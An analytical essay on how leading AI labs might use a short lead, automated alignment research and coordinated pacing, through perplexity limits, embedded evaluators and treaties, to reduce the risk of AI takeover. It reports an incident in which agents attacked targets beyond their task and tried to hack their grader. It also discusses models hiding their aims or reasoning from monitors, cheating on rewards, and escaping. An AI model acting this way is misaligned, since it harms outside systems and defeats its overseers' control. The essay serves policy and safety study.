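Whether Anthropic's pretraining delay is worthwhile depends on how much researchers can do in a few weeks or months. Amodei saw little point in a slowdown in 2023. He compares studying the risks of that year's models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" for learning how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

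In the summer's Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents worked as a group, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the system that graded them. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months, a stronger group with similar faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, a month of safety work in early 2027 is worth much more than a month in 2028.

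### Four uses for the time

The most obvious use of the extra months is to study what current models do wrong. METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August, and a lab with more staff could investigate many smaller incidents in the same way. AI systems can help by reading long records of agents' behaviour.

A lab can also repair the way it trains models. Anthropic has described how staff might audit a model at several points in training, using many methods at once. If they saw signs of misalignment, they would quickly look for a rough cause, rewind the fine-tuning (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour) as far as necessary, and try again. If attempts kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and try to explain why alignment looked so hard. Rewinding saves a lot of time, but only if the fault arose in fine-tuning; a lab that traces it to pretraining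 may have to repeat months of work.

Testing safeguards is easier to speed up, because a hundred testers can attack a classifier at the same time. Having AI systems do alignment research could speed up all the other kinds of safety work. But each kind still has steps that more people and chips do little to shorten.

| Work | What more people or chips speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
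| Studying current models | Reading records and running many experiments at once | Waiting for rare failures to appear |
| Repairing training | Looking for causes and designing repairs | Retraining and auditing, one attempt after another |
| Testing safeguards | Trying many kinds of attack | Seeing how real users and attackers adapt |
| Having AI do alignment research | Proposing ideas and testing them | People understanding the results well enough to rely on them |

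The slow steps in a repair limit how much AI can speed it up. In an invented example, Alder has a lead of 90 days, and each round of repair takes 30 days: 20 to find the cause and design a fix, and 10 to retrain the model and audit it again. Alder can complete three rounds. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, a round takes 12 days and Alder can complete seven. Repairs are then only two and a half times as fast, so k in the break-even sum would be 2.5 instead of 10. Even if the first part took no time, Alder could complete only nine rounds.

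### How much time people think it would take

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, whereas Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. Lifland does not believe anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the research.

These two estimates conflict less than they seem to. A year that cut the risk from 40% to 20% would halve it but still leave a one-in-five chance of catastrophe. The sharper disagreement is over Amodei's claim in November that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He did not say how many years that would take.

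Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo gives the most detailed reasons why a few months is too short, in the July interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise. A capable, misaligned model might conceal its aims until it no longer needs to, so the worst failures may be hidden, and the lab could not quickly learn from them. Reaching superintelligence may also take several changes of method, each with its own training runs, and a lab that has to stop and redo a few of them will lose more than a few months in total. Safety features may also make training slower.

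Kokotajlo expects the safety work to take more than a year, and doubts that humans alone could finish it in a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, as able as humans and thinking 100 times as fast, could finish in a few years. He also argues that nobody has ever solved a problem this deep in three months. This is weaker than his other reasons, because no past problem had a billion researchers working on it. But his optimistic case assumes that the AI researchers are already aligned, and producing aligned researchers is a large part of the problem.

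Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* quantifies the value of time by estimating, for each level of willingness to act, how likely the world is to reach that level and how likely AI systems would then be to take over. The figures are his personal judgement and are not based on a calculation.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | Chance of this much will | Risk of AI takeover |
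|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading company, which spends its lead | 2 to 9 months | 25% | 20% |
| D | A small group of staff at the leading company | Little or none | 45% | 45% |
| E | Hardly anyone | None | 15% | 75% |

Together these figures imply an overall risk of about 38%. Risk falls by 25 percentage points between Plan D and Plan C, which has a few months of lead. This is the largest fall between neighbouring plans except the one from E to D. It supports the lead-time argument less strongly than its size suggests, because the company in Plan C takes misalignment seriously and the one in Plan D mostly does not. Some of the fall must therefore come from greater care rather than extra time, and a careful company that lost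 its lead would not necessarily face Plan D's 45% risk.

Greenblatt now seems less hopeful about the value of a company's lead than when he estimated a 20% risk. He has since drafted a roadmap with Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project for a responsible company that leads by 1 to 12 months. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* (2026), they consider takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome" even if the company follows their plan. This is hard to reconcile with the 20% figure, although the roadmap is a rough draft by two people, and the most likely of several outcomes can still have a probability below half.

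### When another year stops being worth it

Delay also has drawbacks, even if no rival is racing. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, estimates how much safety each year of delay must add to be worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much one cares about people alive today compared with humanity's long-term survival.

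Carlsmith thinks this is easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades, because researchers will make the easiest improvements first. Greenblatt's figures fit this. At the midpoint of each range, Plan B gives researchers about a year and a half more than Plan C and lowers the risk by 7 points, or more than 4 points a year. Plan A adds another eight years and lowers the risk by 6 more points, or about 0.75 points a year. By Carlsmith's test, the first extra year or two is clearly worth it. The later years are still worthwhile for humanity's survival, but for people alive today the benefits and drawbacks are about equal.

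According to Carlsmith, Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in 2026 when he considered only the interests of people alive today. Even if the initial risk is 99%, the value of delaying depends on how fast the risk falls, and Bostrom generally found that delaying more than a few years was not worth it.

These calculations assume that everyone slows down. A company that slows down alone gains only as much time as its lead, and Carlsmith notes that this may not be much if everyone is racing, even if they are racing to gain time for safety. At Greenblatt's rate of 4 or 5 points a year, Anthropic's three-week lead in August would lower the risk by about a quarter of a point. The first weeks might lower it several times faster than average, but the reduction would still be small.

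### Whether the research needs the newest models

Supporters of building first say that a month of safety research achieves more with the most advanced models. Recent experiments suggest that researchers can do much of this work with smaller models, though they may need a large one to test whether it succeeded.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, from April 2026, used two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen series to study how people might supervise AI more capable than themselves. The weaker model was the teacher and the stronger was the student. The experiment measured how much of the gap between them the student closed when it learned only from the teacher's flawed answers. If the teacher scores 60 on a test and the student could reach 80 with perfect teaching, reaching 75 closes three-quarters of the gap.

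Two human researchers spent seven days improving the best existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and raised this to 97%. Their work took 800 combined hours and cost about $18,000.

However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain vanished in production. A method that almost solves a problem in a small model may do nothing for the models people use, and a researcher who has only small models cannot tell whether it will work in larger ones. Access to large models was therefore most valuable at the end of this project, when researchers had to check the result.

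Other problems do not occur in weak models. Researchers cannot learn how a group of agents coordinates a cyberattack from a model that cannot carry one out, so the Hugging Face investigation depended on a frontier system. Anthropic also found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, and researchers can study this only in models that can work together.

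None of this shows that safety research needs a lead. A lab in second place also has large models on which to test a method. Even the AI agents that did the research in Anthropic's April study ran on a publicly available model, while Anthropic's staff had the stronger Mythos Preview. Researchers outside the labs can examine open models that trail the frontier by roughly four to eight months. The leader's advantage is seeing new dangers some months before anyone else. This matters most if the first model to show a new danger is already so dangerous that studying it can't wait until others catch up, and much less if the danger grows gradually over several generations of models.

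### Turning years of research into months

A short lead would be far more valuable if AI systems could do years of alignment research during it. Anthropic says that thousands of AI systems working in parallel could, in principle, do months of human research in hours. The company wants them to take over well-defined problems so that its staff can work on vaguer ones that need human judgement.

The April study supports part of this. If the two human researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent about 112 hours on the problem, while the AI systems spent 800. Much of the AI systems' advantage may therefore have come from working more hours, at only $22 an hour. If a problem divides easily into separate experiments, a lab with a few months to spare can benefit almost as much from cheap labour as from brilliance.

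A larger test followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), automated researchers built on Claude Opus 4.8 each tried to train away one known fault at a time, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or giving in to jailbreaks. They improved results on several safety benchmarks while mostly preserving the model's general abilities. Their best methods could outperform ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

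The comparison favoured the AI systems. The humans averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety, but each had at most eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to improve it after seeing the results, while the AI systems could try something, look at the score and adjust. Still, a lab with a short lead would want to use AI this way. The study is good evidence that AI can already speed up work on faults that people know how to measure.

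#### Checking what the AI researchers find

Both studies used problems whose results could be scored. The August study tested repairs against benchmarks fixed in advance, so an AI researcher could not succeed merely by persuading a person. But Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". A test for deception, for example, catches only the kinds of deception its designers thought of, and Kokotajlo's hidden failures are the ones that have no test.

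*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that handing research to AI could convince people that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to deceive them. Researchers can't directly test how a future superintelligence will behave, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or models with deliberately planted faults, and judge how well the results apply to the real system. According to the paper, mistakes in AI-generated research are likely to be harder to spot than human ones. People may also be unable to follow some arguments about superintelligence, and so unable to find the errors in them.

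Another difficulty is that safety tests may share the same flaw. Suppose a lab runs five tests, each with a 1 in 5 chance of passing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five pass it is about 1 in 3,000. If the same AI system designed all five tests and built the same wrong assumption into each, the chance could be as high as 1 in 5. A lab that produces a thousand results in a month may therefore have much less evidence than it thinks, especially if copies of one model produced them all.

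Anthropic's finding about teams of agents is also worrying, because thousands of AI researchers working together would be a very large team. Better tools, such as Anthropic's "introspection adapters", may help. This training technique gets a model to report behaviours it learned in fine-tuning, and it works on models fine-tuned in very different ways. A lab could use it to question its AI researchers before relying on them, though it would also have to work on a model with a reason to hide what it had learned.

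In Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap, human understanding eventually limits the pace. They expect smarter AI systems to add little beyond a certain level of ability, because the company would have to hold back the systems' research until people understood it well enough to know it was correct. AI can probably turn years of benchmark-driven work into months. The speedup may be closer to Alder's figure of two and a half times for the harder question of whether a new kind of mind is trustworthy, and nobody has yet shown even that much.

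### When to use a short lead

A company with only a few months of lead also has to decide when to use them. Greenblatt and Larsen propose waiting, as Clymer does for Magma. In their plan, the company keeps advancing until its AI systems are capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research. It then stops and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy enough for that work. Pausing later gives the company more help from AI in each month of the pause. The company saves some of the lead because the AI systems will also need time to build their own successors safely.

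The roadmap accepts some risk of losing control on the way to that point, in exchange for more time at the end. It lists cases for slowing down earlier:

- The company cannot control its models even before they reach that level.
- It has a large enough lead to pause twice.
- Its foreign rivals advance mostly by stealing its models and methods, so that slowing down also slows them.

Amodei wants to slow down now, which is consistent with the roadmap if all the leading labs slow down together, since none of them uses up its lead. His own warning about the coming year makes the choice harder for a company acting alone. If a group of agents could seize much of the internet by next autumn, a company that saves its few months for a later, more capable model may suffer that disaster before using them.

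Waiting also requires the company to notice when it has reached the stopping point, and then stop. Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to do worse than their plan. They think companies will pass that point too quickly while insisting on keeping people in charge, and that AI systems will gain control anyway as staff become too slow to follow the work. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which both men helped write, predicts that whoever wins the race will have only a small lead and won't slow down alone.

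## Slowing down together instead of winning a lead

A lab that slows down alone can use only its own lead, which for Anthropic was about three weeks in August. If the leading labs slowed down together, they could gain several months before anyone outside the agreement caught up. By the summer of 2026, many people at the labs wanted to slow down together, or at least to have the option. They had not settled what to limit or how to check that labs complied, and a deal among American companies would still leave out China.

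### What the labs' employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. They asked the US government to work with other countries to help build the technical means and rules for pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face.

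The signatories asked for the means to slow AI down, but did not ask anyone to use them yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes tools for slowing AI "if it ever becomes necessary". This helps explain why so many people signed, since an engineer who thinks the current pace is safe can still agree that the industry should be able to slow down.

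The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who now works at a rival company, Safe Superintelligence. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324 names. Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The day after it was published, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, Axios reported. But the statement is addressed to the government, so endorsing it does not oblige a company to change its own plans.

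Some of the statement's supporters soon wanted more. On 4 August the US congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the statement and called for mandatory rules, citing escapes by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). By September Pachocki believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This claim is much stronger than the statement he signed in July, because it implies that labs will soon need to slow down.

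### Amodei's three steps

In September Amodei proposed a plan for slowing down. He gave two reasons for acting now: AI had begun to speed up its own development since roughly the summer, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts ongoing access like an employee's.
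- **Agreement among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries set common safety standards and limit "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- **Global agreement.** Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Amodei thinks the evaluators are the key to verifying any promise about pace. They would check that a company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help judge the alignment of both the training process and the finished model. He compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator inside a lab could notice that it had started a training run earlier than promised. Rivals might otherwise find out only when the AI went on sale months later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a delay in detection can be enough to make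 an understanding about pace collapse.

Only the second and third steps would slow anyone down, and they need other people's consent. Anthropic took the first step, letting in evaluators, on its own. That was sensible, because a lab that waits for a treaty before it lets in inspectors has less to offer when negotiations begin.

In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for American legislation. Three concern information and would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The other two concern speed. One would set limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, including the 60-to-90-day wait before companies may use a new model to help build the next. The other would control the pace of frontier AI development more generally.

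A lab that slows down alone risks falling behind. A law solves this problem because it applies to the lab's competitors on the same day. It also leaves labs less of the discretion that makes voluntary promises weak. But an American law would not bind developers in China, and its value depends on what Congress is willing to pass.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI proposed limiting how capable models become, whereas Amodei's waiting period limits how quickly one model leads to the next. OpenAI's *Our principles* had already said that the company expected periods of working with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggested a measure that labs could use to tell when they had reached such a point. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman backed it in OpenAI's *People must remain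 in control of the future*.

Under the proposal, labs would adopt a series of common limits. A lab that reached one would stop there until it could show adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, though they also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

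A limit tied to safeguards has an advantage over a fixed wait, because the length of the delay depends on the safety work. A lab that has to wait 60 days may still not know how to monitor its model on day 61, or it may have solved the problem on day 20. But somebody has to decide when the safeguards are good enough, which is much harder than checking whether 60 days have passed.

#### How to calculate it

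Perplexity measures how badly text surprises a model. A language model reads part of a text and gives each possible next word a probability. To calculate perplexity, researchers look only at the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

The part inside the brackets is the average "loss", another name for the same information. Suppose two models read a sentence and predict its last three words.

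| | Probability of word 1 | Probability of word 2 | Probability of word 3 | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1.39 | 4 |
| Stronger model | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 | 2 |

A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and the stronger model's was 2.

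Prediction is also a form of compression. With the right coding method, the weaker model could store these words in two bits each and the stronger one in one bit each. Pachocki regards pretraining as training a very good compressor. He thinks most other methods only make use of the intelligence it produces, so progress in compression is the best guide to progress in AI.

Some evidence supports him. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete, and that improvements in it have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Perplexity may also be a better basis for a limit than computing power. As a METR employee pointed out, much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using chips more efficiently. A lab could therefore obey a cap on computing power and still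 train a much stronger model each year, but the improvement would show up as lower perplexity.

#### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures and offered to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results, so it does not measure whatever a model gains at that stage.

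OpenAI's models show how large those gains can be. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal loss, yet Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. If these are scores on Epoch AI's index, as seems likely, the gap equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have allowed GPT-5.2 and most of the advances in reasoning between them.

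The limit on pretraining would matter more today. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's pretraining has improved greatly from GPT-5.3 onwards, and that the company's next internal model is even further ahead. But Lorica reports Anthropic's point that such a limit would give labs an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning. This could make models less safe, since a model trained on rewards may learn to cheat to get them. Anthropic adds that labs could use the delay to find better ways to train, and might then advance faster once the limit rose.

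#### Comparing one lab with another

Labs also measure perplexity in different ways. Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Smaller tokens are easier to predict, so the perplexity of a model that uses them looks lower.

Suppose Alder's tokenizer splits a passage into 100 tokens and its model has a perplexity of 10, while Birch's splits the same passage into 125 tokens and its model has a perplexity of 7. Alder's model predicted the passage better despite its higher perplexity, because its total loss was about 230 (100 × ln 10), compared with about 243 (125 × ln 7) for Birch's. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for the difference in token counts by converting the scores to a common number of tokens, which raises Birch's to about 11.4.

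The choice of text is harder to correct for. A model trained on newspapers will predict newspapers better, so a lab could improve its score, deliberately or not, by training on material that resembles the test. A shared test would have to use text that no lab had seen. OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of such text for its chart, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of how it was measured.

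Even a fair comparison can favour the model that is right less often, because perplexity also penalises misplaced confidence, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. On a test where every question has two possible answers, a model that is right 90% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 99.9% has a perplexity of about 2, no better than tossing a coin. A model that is right only 80% of the time but gives its choice a probability of 80% has a better perplexity, 1.65. Pretrained models are usually better calibrated than the first model, so this is probably a smaller problem than the other two.

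Mowshowitz thinks the figures still have some use. He thinks regulators could start by comparing each lab's new models with its earlier ones, which avoids most of the problems with tokenizers. Ajeya Cotra of METR also considers perplexity a natural measure for many kinds of pacing.

The most serious weakness is in deciding where to set the limit. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity. A government could measure the next model's perplexity to three decimal places and still not know whether the model can take over a computer network. Perplexity would work better as a trigger for close testing than as proof that a model below the limit is safe.

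### The White House Accord and what outsiders could check

The only joint commitment so far is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits, and reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended the meeting. The White House was considering whether to give the terms legal force.

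Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An outside audit is a little more than self-policing, but the description is fair about pace, because a company could satisfy every auditor and still train its next model as fast as it can.

The proposals differ in what an outsider would be able to verify:

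| Scheme | What it would limit | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No limit on speed | Internal controls, audits and board oversight |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | No limit on speed | Whether a lab keeps its commitments, how it trains, and what goes wrong |
| Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait | How soon a new model helps to build the next | When the lab finished the model, and when the model began that work |
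| OpenAI's common limits | How capable a model may become before safeguards catch up | Perplexity, and whether people can still monitor the model |
| Anthropic's published measurements | No limit on speed | AI's share of AI research, oversight of AI agents, and use of computing power |

The last row comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives the company's own figures. These cover some changes that perplexity doesn't measure. If a lab responded to a limit on pretraining by moving its chips to reinforcement learning, the change would appear in its use of computing power. If AI systems were taking over the research, their share of the work would rise before the effect appeared in finished models. Lorica also wants to track how much of the development AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

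Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI has not said where its first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. Amodei's evaluators could check this, since they would already be inside the labs. They could run a secret test text through each company's model and report only whether the result was above or below the limit. The two companies' proposals are therefore more compatible than their public disagreement suggests.

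OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor a model, which is a judgement and harder to verify than a date or a perplexity score. A model that can hide its reasoning might pass such a test because the monitors would not know what they had missed. Evaluators could reduce this danger by planting known faults in test models and counting how many the lab's monitors catch, though the monitors might still miss kinds of faults that nobody thought to plant.

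### What antitrust law allows

Companies cannot simply agree to slow down. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The main obstacle in the United States is the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised one another to delay their next models, a court might treat that as an agreement to withhold better products from customers.

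An agreement among labs to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its motive is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, which the society said protected public safety. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. A 1969 case is closer to the labs' situation. The government accused American car manufacturers of agreeing to hold back pollution-control technology, and they settled. Both cases involve competitors agreeing on how fast to innovate, although the car manufacturers were delaying a safety improvement and the labs would be delaying a hazard.

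The law leaves room for a good deal short of this:

- A company may slow down by its own decision, as Anthropic did when it delayed pretraining.
- Competitors may usually do safety research together or develop technical standards, provided that the benefits outweigh any harm to competition.
- Companies may jointly ask the government for a law that limits them all, and then obey it.

OpenAI's proposal seems to suit these rules. Kaplan describes it as a set of common limits that each lab could adopt on its own. But separate announcements would not protect the companies if they had privately agreed on the limits beforehand. Private talks about when each lab will train its next model would be riskier than a published perplexity chart.

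Congress could remove most of the legal doubt by writing the limits into law or exempting a supervised agreement from antitrust rules. The Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defence when they carry out certain voluntary agreements that the government has approved for national defence, but it is uncertain whether an AI slowdown would qualify. The Accord does not settle the matter, because a president's presence at the signing does not by itself make an agreement between competitors legal.

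Antitrust law therefore gives labs a reason to seek government help. It is a poor excuse for doing nothing, though, because it does not prevent any lab from slowing down first, letting evaluators in or publishing its figures.

### A lead over China as room to slow down

The lead-time argument also applies to competition between countries. If American labs agree to slow down, Chinese labs get a chance to catch up, and the agreement becomes harder to keep as they get closer. A long American lead would let American labs slow down for longer, so supporters of this view want the United States to protect the lead by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing could give developers time for safety work without giving up either their commercial advantage or America's lead.

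The table uses an invented example to show how much time such a lead could provide if one or both countries slow down. In the example, American labs are ahead by nine months of full-speed progress.

| American pace | Chinese pace | Time until China draws level | Delay gained by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters speed | Full speed | 36 months | 9 months |
| Half speed | Full speed | 18 months | 9 months |
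| Half speed | Three-quarters speed | 36 months | 18 months |
| Half speed | Half speed | Never | Grows by 6 months a year |

If China continues at full speed, American labs can delay by no more than their lead before China catches up, however gradually they slow down. With a nine-month lead, they could pause for nine months or spread the same delay over three years. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but he estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, so the lead alone would be enough for his plan only if the most favourable estimates are right.

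Export controls could provide the rest. In the third row, they slow Chinese labs to three-quarters speed, and the delay doubles. This is the best argument for combining them with a slowdown, but it depends on the controls having a large effect. That is uncertain, since Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 with about one-eleventh of the estimated computing power. Distillation could help or harm the plan. If Chinese labs rely on copying American models, they will slow down when American labs do, but until then copying keeps them close. Willison reports that Amodei has called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations" while insisting that Anthropic never sought a ban on open-weight models.

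In the last row, the lead no longer matters. Two countries that slow down equally can gain time for as long as both keep the agreement. A lead is most useful while they have no agreement, or as insurance in case one breaks it.

#### Critics of racing between countries

In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that accelerating AI to reach AGI first is not in a powerful country's own interest. They say a race would make catastrophe more likely, partly by making relations between nuclear powers less stable, and would give safety research less chance to succeed. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the loser. In their view, international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits that people expect from winning, at much lower risk.

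Amodei could answer that he wants a lead so that American labs can slow down. This is different from racing to the finish, but the Chinese government may not see the difference. Export controls that double the time available for safety work also look like an attempt to keep China permanently behind. If Chinese leaders conclude that they are in a race for survival, they may spend more on AI and be less willing to discuss limits. The controls could then make the last row of the table harder to reach.

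Whether countries should slow down together depends largely on how bad it would be to come second. Amodei fears that authoritarian governments will build models more powerful than America's. If the first country to develop superintelligence gained permanent control over all the others, even a small chance of losing would be a strong reason to protect the lead. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that the winner would gain less control than that, both countries have less to lose by slowing down and more reason to weigh that loss against the risk that nobody controls the AI.

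The AI Futures Project has called for the United States to pause first and negotiate afterwards. Under the table's assumptions, if three months of talks during a full American pause failed, American labs could restart with six months of their nine-month lead left. Giving up part of that lead would be a more credible sign that the United States means to stop than promises made while its labs raced ahead. However, China would have a reason to prolong the talks, since every month would bring its labs closer. A published deadline would limit that loss, but China would then know how long it had to hold out.

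Who slows down first matters less if the other side already wants an agreement. Negotiators could then prepare inspections before anyone slows down, and the leading side could save its lead for the period when verification is new and unreliable. If neither side trusts the other enough to begin, one of them has to accept a loss first, and a country with a lead of several months can do this more easily than a company with a lead of three weeks.

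#### What the two governments have agreed

The talks so far have fallen well short of this. In September 2026 the United States took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, which Amodei applauded. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked Chinese computers, officials could use the hotline to explain that it was an accident before Beijing treated it as an act of war. But a hotline does not limit what either country builds or let either inspect the other's labs. American labs that slow down today would therefore have to assume that China's will carry on, as in the first two rows of the table.

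### Whether the leaders are protecting themselves

The companies proposing these limits also have the most to protect. Sacks called the slowdown proposal regulatory capture, and Chinese commentators accused American firms of trying to turn a short lead into a lasting barrier. Amodei acknowledges his company has faced the same accusation for years.

Rules can favour large companies. If a compulsory audit cost $10 million, it would take almost a tenth of Z.ai's 2025 revenue, but less than a thousandth of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Governments can reduce this effect by exempting small developers, as California did by writing SB 53 for large ones. Such an exemption works less well if a small company can build a dangerous model cheaply, and the Chinese labs' progress suggests this may soon be possible.

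A limit on capability, by contrast, affects the leader first. If Alder reaches the limit and has to wait six months, Birch, which is four months behind, can continue at full speed and catch up two months before the wait ends. Under OpenAI's proposal, the leading lab would therefore lose its technical lead, though the proposal might still protect its business. Once everyone has stopped at the same limit, a new company cannot win customers with a much better model, and the established ones keep their brands and contracts.

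Supporters of the proposals can also point to what the labs have given up. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures gives competitors a clearer view of where the company stands. OpenAI says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". These sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than a call for new laws, though the pause followed an accident, and carrying on as before would have embarrassed the company.

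Yudkowsky and Soares, who have no frontier lab to protect, also argue for limits, and they want far stricter rules than Amodei does. Häggström and the AI Futures Project also think the labs' proposals are too weak. The charge of regulatory capture tends to overlook another self-interested motive, which is that a leading company may welcome a mild law because it expects a harsher one. Hashim criticized Anthropic's draft bill as weaker than one already under discussion.

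Suspicion is most reasonable towards measures that burden only competitors. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation slow Chinese labs but not American ones. Amodei argues that these measures make it safer for American labs to slow down, and the longer lead would give them more time for safety work if they did. If they keep going at full speed, they will have a longer lead and more customers, but safety researchers will have no more time than before.
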